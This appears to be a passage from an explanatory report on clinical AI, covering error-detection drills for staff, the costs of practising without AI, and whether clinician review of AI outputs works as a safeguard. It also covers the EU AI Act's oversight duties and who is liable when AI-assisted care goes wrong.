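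In the briefing, the instructor explains that the navigation might fail or might work throughout, and that the results won't go into anyone's personnel file. Nothing should go wrong in about a third of the drills. Abandoning a working system is also a mistake, and if something went wrong in every drill, staff would learn to always distrust the display.

The silent-fault exercise begins with ten normal minutes because people check a tool less after it has been right for a while. The instructor then shifts the display. The surgeon can detect the shift by touching a known point on the bone and checking where the screen shows the instrument's tip. If nobody notices within ten minutes, the instructor moves on without comment.

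**The obvious fault** is a blank screen. It is easy to notice, so this part tests what the team does next. The surgeon should say that the navigation has failed, stop moving the instrument and find a landmark through the endoscope. If the landmarks are unclear, the surgeon should end the operation.

In the debriefing, before showing the recording, the instructor asks each person what they noticed, because people who have seen it tend to remember being suspicious even if they weren't. The team then watches the displayed position beside the true one. If the nurse saw the surgeon hesitate but kept quiet, the instructor asks why. The team ends by choosing one change, such as checking a landmark every ten minutes and before any step near the eye or brain. A few months later, the team can repeat the drill with a different fault.

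The drill needs a model head, a room and an instructor who can alter the display. A ward can run a cheaper exercise with printed screens. The instructor gives a nurse a low risk score and a set of observations that don't fit it, then sees whether the nurse checks the time of the last update.

### Does training help people catch errors?

There is very little evidence that training keeps staff able to spot failures or work without the tool. In a trial in Pakistan, faulty ChatGPT advice misled doctors even though they had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

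Hunter and colleagues have designed a trial that could help settle whether drills with planted errors teach clinicians to catch an AI's real ones. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would have no AI, the second would have AI advice, and the third would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors, with feedback on whether they had noticed them. If the drill works, the third group should follow fewer of the AI's unplanted mistakes than the second. The researchers would also compare overall scores, in case the drill made students reject good advice. Nobody seems to have published results from such a trial.

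There is better evidence that skills learned in a simulator carry over to patients. Velicki and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which virtual-reality training improved surgeons' performance in the operating room, and another study in which simulator practice improved keyhole suturing. But those surgeons were practising hand movements. Noticing that a normal-looking display is wrong is a different skill, and a simulator may make it too easy because people expect something to happen there.

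To catch AI errors, staff probably need clinical knowledge as well as lessons about the psychology of trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results. Even a sceptical doctor can't tell when a tool has missed early heart failure on an X-ray without knowing what it looks like. Ordinary clinical teaching may therefore help staff catch AI errors as much as a course on AI does.

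### What professional bodies and medical schools ask for

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has one of the more specific frameworks, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), which experts agreed on through a formal consensus process. It recommends that endoscopists first become competent in standard procedures, then learn the principles of AI, recognise the biases that affect people who work with it, and avoid relying on it too much. It also recommends that departments keep monitoring performance after they introduce the tool. The main recommendations do not include a minimum number of unaided procedures.

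In ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes similar advice from an international federation, which wants training programmes to protect unaided scanning while adding lessons on AI. In *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (2026), the British Society of Echocardiography warns that operators who don't have to stay actively involved may come to rely too much on the tool.

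For health workers in general, Misra and colleagues propose three levels of training. Every clinician would spend a few hours on the basics, partly because patients will ask about AI. Most would also need training on the particular tools they use. A few would become clinical champions, who help choose and monitor tools. Their work typically starts at least two years before a tool goes live.

Medical education has been slow to cover AI. Misra and colleagues cite a review of the curricula for 71 UK postgraduate specialties, which found few digital skills of any kind. Ong and colleagues report that some organisations have begun to define what medical students should know about AI, but without much consistency or influence so far. Smith and Ives (2025) report in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* that, as of March 2025, the codes of conduct for UK doctors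 and nurses did not mention AI. A new doctor can therefore pass every required exam without having to show that they can spot a wrong AI output.

### What practice without AI costs

Training takes up staff time that the ward has to cover. If a ward with 30 nurses copied the EU's rule for pilots, at 16 hours a year each, it would need 480 hours a year, more than a quarter of a full-time job, not counting the instructors' time. The programme in the table is far smaller, but even five hours a year for each nurse would add up to 150 hours.

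A more serious objection is that practising without a helpful tool may harm the patients seen that day. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial in which breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists. At those rates, a programme that screened 1,000 women without AI to keep its radiologists in practice could expect to find one or two fewer cancers.

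Practising colonoscopy without AI may preserve endoscopists' skills, but they may miss more adenomas while practising. Suppose a department does 2,000 procedures a year and reserves 10% of them for unaided practice. In the 44 trials that Zhou cites, endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without it. At those rates, they would miss adenomas in about 16 more patients during the 200 practice procedures than if they had used AI. If the AI is unavailable for 2% of the year, 40 procedures would be affected. Even if practice completely prevented a fall of 6 percentage points in the unaided detection rate, it would help only two or three of those 40 patients.

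On those figures, the practice does more harm than good. But an endoscopist's skill also matters when the AI is on, because the AI misses some growths. If practice raised detection by one percentage point in the other 1,760 procedures, endoscopists would find adenomas in about 18 more patients, which would more than make up for the loss. Nobody has measured whether practice has this effect.

The calculation also depends on how much the tool helps, because patients lose nothing when staff work without a tool that makes no difference to results. At Zhou's hospital, endoscopists found adenomas in 40.1% of procedures with AI and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using the system. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists gained nothing from AI either.

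Hospitals can let staff practise without AI and avoid much of the risk to patients by using cases where nobody's care depends on the answer, such as stored scans. With new scans, a radiologist can record an opinion before looking at the AI's, so the patient gets both. This is harder during a colonoscopy, because a second look makes the procedure longer. Trainees are the most difficult case, because they stand to gain the most from AI but also most need to learn to work without it. One solution would be to show the boxes the AI draws around possible growths only on the supervisor's screen. The trainee would have to search unaided, and the supervisor could point out a missed growth before the camera moved past it.

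## Is it reasonable to rely on clinicians as the safeguard?

Training can make clinicians better at catching AI errors, but hospitals and regulators still have to decide how much patient safety should depend on clinicians. Several prominent articles in 2026 argued that hospitals and regulators rely on clinicians too much. The evidence mostly supports that criticism, but that doesn't mean patients would be safer if nobody checked the AI's output.

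### The case for clinician review

A clinician often has information about the patient that the tool lacks. A record may list a blood thinner that the patient stopped taking two weeks ago, and software that reads only the record can't take that change into account. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The advice may fit the blood results, but the clinician can talk to the patient and choose another treatment, perhaps because the patient can't see well enough to inject safely.

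Clinicians can also adapt to a change on the day it happens. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, writes that it is broadly accepted that safe health care depends on people who can adjust to disruption and uncertainty. A doctor who hears that the laboratory has a new troponin test can immediately start reading the results differently, while a model may need retraining.

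Finally, an injured patient can hold a doctor to account by asking them to explain a decision, suing them, or complaining to the body that licenses them. Patients can't make that kind of complaint about a model, because models don't hold medical licences.

Doctors want to be the safeguard. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, a network for physicians, in which 99% said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations and none thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions without them. Doctors have an obvious interest in that answer, so the survey is better evidence of what they will accept than of what is safe.

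### When review becomes a formality

The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) argues that this policy is moving responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't count on clinician review as a failsafe.

In their example, a specialist judges a lump on a patient's thyroid ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the specialist goes along with the tool, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the specialist overrides it, they have to reassure the patient and justify in writing not doing a biopsy. If the tool then proves right, the patient comes to harm and the specialist may face a claim for delaying cancer treatment.

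A needless biopsy is less likely to end in a lawsuit than a missed cancer, so when the tool flags a possible cancer, the doctor has a reason to go along with it even when fairly sure it is wrong. More training wouldn't help here, because the doctor has already noticed the probable error.

Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in *The Lancet*, as summarised for a global health forum by Pakenham-Walsh (2026). They say review often turns into "superficial reviews and cursory approvals" because of time pressure, automation bias and the way institutions work. They also argue that one reviewer can't detect harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. That is plausible, since a doctor rarely sees enough patients to spot a tool's bias against even one group. In many poorer countries, clinicians have so many patients that constant review is unrealistic and may add risk.

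In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, law professor Price (2026) explains how so much of the oversight work reaches the clinician. Price describes three levels of oversight: central bodies such as the FDA, the hospital, and the individual clinician. FDA guidance leaves clinicians to check the basis for a tool's recommendations, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. Hospitals are supposed to test tools locally, but many small or underfunded ones lack the specialists to do this and turn to their clinicians instead. The clinician is therefore left with work that the other two levels haven't done, and usually has less information and time than either.

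These three articles make arguments based on experiments like those described earlier, in which clinicians missed many wrong outputs. Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians' review is a formality on real wards, though nearly half of the clinicians surveyed about Epic's summary tool were comfortable relying on it with little verification.

### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

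Even careful review can make results worse, because a reviewer can change right answers as well as wrong ones. If a tool produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong, a clinician who catches and corrects 60% of the wrong ones (30) but also overturns 4% of the correct ones (38) increases the number of errors from 50 to 58.

| Tool's output | Number | Clinician changes | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
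| Wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Correct | 950 | 38 | 38 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68 | 58 |

The tool alone would have made 50 errors. The clinician's review raises that to 58, even though the clinician catches most of the tool's mistakes and accepts 96% of its correct answers.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the clinician catches more errors than the number of correct outputs they overturn:

Catch rate × error rate > overturn rate × (1 − error rate)

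In the example, the left side is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030 and the right side is 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038. The clinician would break even by overturning 30 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 3.2%. This break-even percentage falls as the tool improves.

| Tool's error rate | Highest overturn rate at which a clinician who catches 60% of errors does no harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

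A clinician whose reviews improved the results of an old version of a tool could therefore make a better version's results worse by reviewing them in the same way.

The same condition means more than half of the clinician's overrides have to be right. In the example, only 30 of the 68 (44%) are. A hospital could check this by following up only the overrides, without finding every error the tool makes.

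The calculation assumes that the clinician always replaces a wrong answer with the right one, and it counts every error as equally bad. If the 30 errors the clinician caught were missed cancers and the 38 new ones were unnecessary repeat scans, patients would be better off with the review. A hospital could therefore make it easier to override a tool in the safer direction. For example, a nurse could always call a doctor to a patient with a low risk score, but would need a second opinion before dismissing a high one.

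### When AI does better alone

Doctors failed this test in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues. When only one of the two, doctor or model, was right at first, the doctors gave 78 wrong final answers. They would have given only 48 if they had always accepted the model's answer.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to those same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. This contradicts what health computing specialists call the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a person and a computer together will do better than either alone. Medical Economics lists studies in which AI outperformed physicians, including in simulated examinations and at choosing tests economically. eMarketer reports that Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, Neal Khosla, who runs a health technology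 company, and Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist, conclude that keeping people in the loop may make care worse. At least the Khoslas have a financial interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic shows that it could be true.

However, most test cases remove the clinician's main advantage, because somebody has already examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and written them down. The doctor and the model therefore have the same information. Written cases don't include patients who have stopped taking a blood thinner without telling anyone. They also have a known answer, the blood results are up to date and the network never fails. Many participants had never used an advanced generative model, so they may have been unusually bad at working with one.

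Simulated consultations answer part of this objection, because the AI has to ask for the information itself, but they still differ from ordinary care. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) discusses MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft says could cut testing costs by about 20%. The paper notes that nobody had verified such claims in clinics, and concludes that human review remains essential. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the argument for human review now depends less on how well they reason and more on what they don't know about the patient.

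This suggests using clinicians where they have information the tool lacks. A ward doctor who has spoken to the patient may well improve on a risk score. A radiologist who has only the same image as a very accurate tool is more likely to fail the test.

### Knowledge, time, authority and the means to act

Davy van de Sande and colleagues argue that involving a clinician is not enough by itself. They set four conditions for meaningful oversight, according to Duke Health's *Comment*. The right-hand column below gives an example of how each could go unmet.

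| Condition | What it means | How it could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The clinician understands the system | A doctor doesn't know that the tool performs badly after brain surgery |
| Time | The clinician can assess the output | A radiologist has a few seconds for each scan |
| Authority | The clinician may challenge the recommendation | A nurse needs a manager's permission to ignore an alert |
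| Practical ability to intervene | The clinician can change what happens | A nurse can't find the pump's manual mode |

A hospital that meets three of the conditions can still have useless oversight. A nurse may know exactly what is wrong and have permission to stop the pump, but be unable to find the manual mode.

Time to check is the easiest condition to promise and then take away. A GP who spends three minutes checking each of 25 AI-drafted notes needs 75 minutes a day. If the practice bought the AI scribe to fit in more appointments, the GP won't have that time.

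Some recent evidence about authority comes from *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. The report found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real nurses. She spends a week looking for somebody who can override the AI system that schedules her shifts, and finds nobody. During one shift, she deals with at least eight kinds of AI, and her work on the ward includes checking AI-generated summaries and orders for errors and suggesting corrections.

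Staffing determines how much time a nurse has to check the tools used to treat patients, so scheduling software matters here even though it doesn't treat patients itself. If nobody on site can change a rota, that also raises the question of who could suspend a faulty risk score at two in the morning. Because the character is a composite, the example can't show how common these problems are.

Doctors usually have more formal authority than nurses, but the thyroid example shows that using it can be a burden. A hospital could reduce that burden by accepting a one-line reason for an override and by stating in its policy that it will support a clinician who overrides a tool in good faith.

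### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act makes most of these conditions legal requirements for high-risk systems, which are likely to include most diagnostic tools, triage software and clinical decision support. Article 14 requires the companies that make these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard that output and stop the system. Those people should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article specifically mentions.

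Article 26 requires hospitals and others that use the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). Hospitals also have to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

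The list in Article 26 covers knowledge and authority but doesn't mention time. A hospital could count time as part of "support", or it could train its staff thoroughly and give them authority on paper but leave them too busy to use it.

The starting date depends on the type of tool. Dennstädt and colleagues say that the duties for high-risk systems become enforceable in August 2026. But the Act as passed gave AI in products that need outside certification, including many medical devices, until August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving that date to August 2028 at the latest. Many hospitals could use the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study cited by Dennstädt and colleagues felt ready for the Act.

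The US has no general equivalent. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) notes that there is no national policy for AI outside the FDA's remit. Under a 2016 law, some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from FDA regulation, partly because a clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. A regulator can therefore leave a tool unchecked partly because clinicians are able to review its advice, even if they don't have time to.

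Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. A new framework wouldn't necessarily affect software the FDA doesn't regulate.

### Who is liable when review fails?

Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing the legal blame for AI recommendations they had little control over and couldn't fully understand. They compare this with self-driving cars. In many Tesla crashes, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact, yet in countries such as the UK the driver would probably be liable.

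In England and Wales, the clinician is the easiest person to blame. A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor's care fell below an acceptable standard and caused harm. To sue the developer, the patient usually has to find and prove a defect in software that experts may struggle to interpret, which is slow and expensive. The main product liability law, from 1987, appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. Liability also depends on the product's condition when the maker supplied it, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count.

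The doctor's employer normally pays, because employers are legally liable for their employees' negligence. But the court still has to find the doctor at fault. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in a serious error can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Some recover partly by learning from what went wrong, which is harder if nobody can explain why the tool gave its answer.

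The doctor could try to recover some of the money from the developer, but would again have to show that the software was defective, and the contract may rule out such a claim. The EU has since passed a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. The directive covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, so it will be years before it is clear how courts apply it to clinical AI.

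In most US states, health care providers are liable if something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), he describes a standoff between hospitals and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for what they do. Bettelheim reports on a wrongful death case in Alabama that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, which shows that a contract can let a developer use clinician review as a legal defence.

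Other courts may be moving the opposite way. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants the law to divide responsibility. In late October 2026, it published a framework that criticises contract terms protecting vendors from the cost of claims (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The framework also gives separate duties to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In November, the AMA called for new laws along these lines.

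| Who | What the AMA wants |
|---|---|
| Physicians | Protection from liability if they used the tool as intended |
| Developers | Adequate liability insurance, and disclosure of the product's limits and performance |
| Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require a particular tool | Responsibility for harm from its errors |

The principle is that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to understand a risk and prevent it. That makes sense when a model is trained on faulty labels, which only the developer can fix, or when a hospital changes its blood test without telling the people who run its risk score.

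But if a tool's instructions tell physicians to verify every output, a busy doctor who skims a draft and signs it isn't using the tool "as intended" and might get no protection. The Federation of State Medical Boards, meanwhile, has published principles that the AMA reads as making the physician solely liable. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that he was surprised by the emphasis on physicians, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI poorly.

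Moving some of the liability from doctors to developers and hospitals could make doctors less careful, but probably not by much. Doctors already seem to fear lawsuits, and research on attention suggests that people miss a reliable tool's errors because they have sensibly turned to other work. The move would also give developers a reason to repair their tools and hospitals a reason to allow more time for checking. No experiment has tested whether shifting liability has these effects.

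### The alternatives

The smallest change is to give clinicians clear and limited roles while they remain in the loop, as Price recommends. A radiographer, for example, could confirm that a scan belongs to the right patient and is sharp enough to read, without vouching for the AI's diagnosis. Somebody else would then have to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

Lawton and colleagues suggest that, instead of recommending insulin, the software could predict the patient's blood results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, for the clinician and patient to discuss. This leaves the decision with people who understand the patient's wishes. But a wrong prediction can mislead as easily as a wrong recommendation. The radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses followed GPT-4's mistakes more often than those who saw one.

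**Stronger testing before use** would remove some errors before any clinician had to catch them, but the rarer the errors need to be, the more cases the test requires. If a tool makes no errors in 300 representative cases, its developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and the same number for each group of patients that needs its own guarantee. The result applies only to the version and conditions tested. It may no longer hold after a hospital changes its scanner, and a small hospital may be unable to repeat the test.

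Under **central monitoring**, people who can compare thousands of cases would look for errors. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do this, because hospitals struggle to find flaws in systems they can't see inside. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Monitoring mostly finds errors after they have reached patients, and a vendor can't tell that an output was wrong unless the hospital shares what happened next. A vendor that monitors its own product also has a commercial reason not to look too hard. Abulibdeh and colleagues would give communities control over governance, including the authority to suspend a harmful system. That would be more independent, but a community panel would need technical help and might be slow to act.

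Price's long-term answer is **tools that work alone**. The FDA would ask developers to show how a tool performs with minimal oversight from clinicians, including in places with little medical expertise, and experts would then audit random samples of its work. Developers could no longer assume that a careful clinician would catch the errors, and a clinic without a specialist would know how well the tool performs without one. An early version may be emerging in Utah, where the company Doctronic is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals and has obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson sees this as a sign that technology companies may start to accept some of the liability.

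Many doctors object in principle to AI working without a clinician. The AMA distinguishes AI as a tool that supports health care from the practice of medicine. Hospitals worry that an AI agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. Silent failures are also more dangerous when the AI works alone, because an audit of random samples may take weeks to find what a nurse at the bedside would see that day. A clinic that adopts such a tool because it has no specialist will have nobody to take over when the tool stops working.
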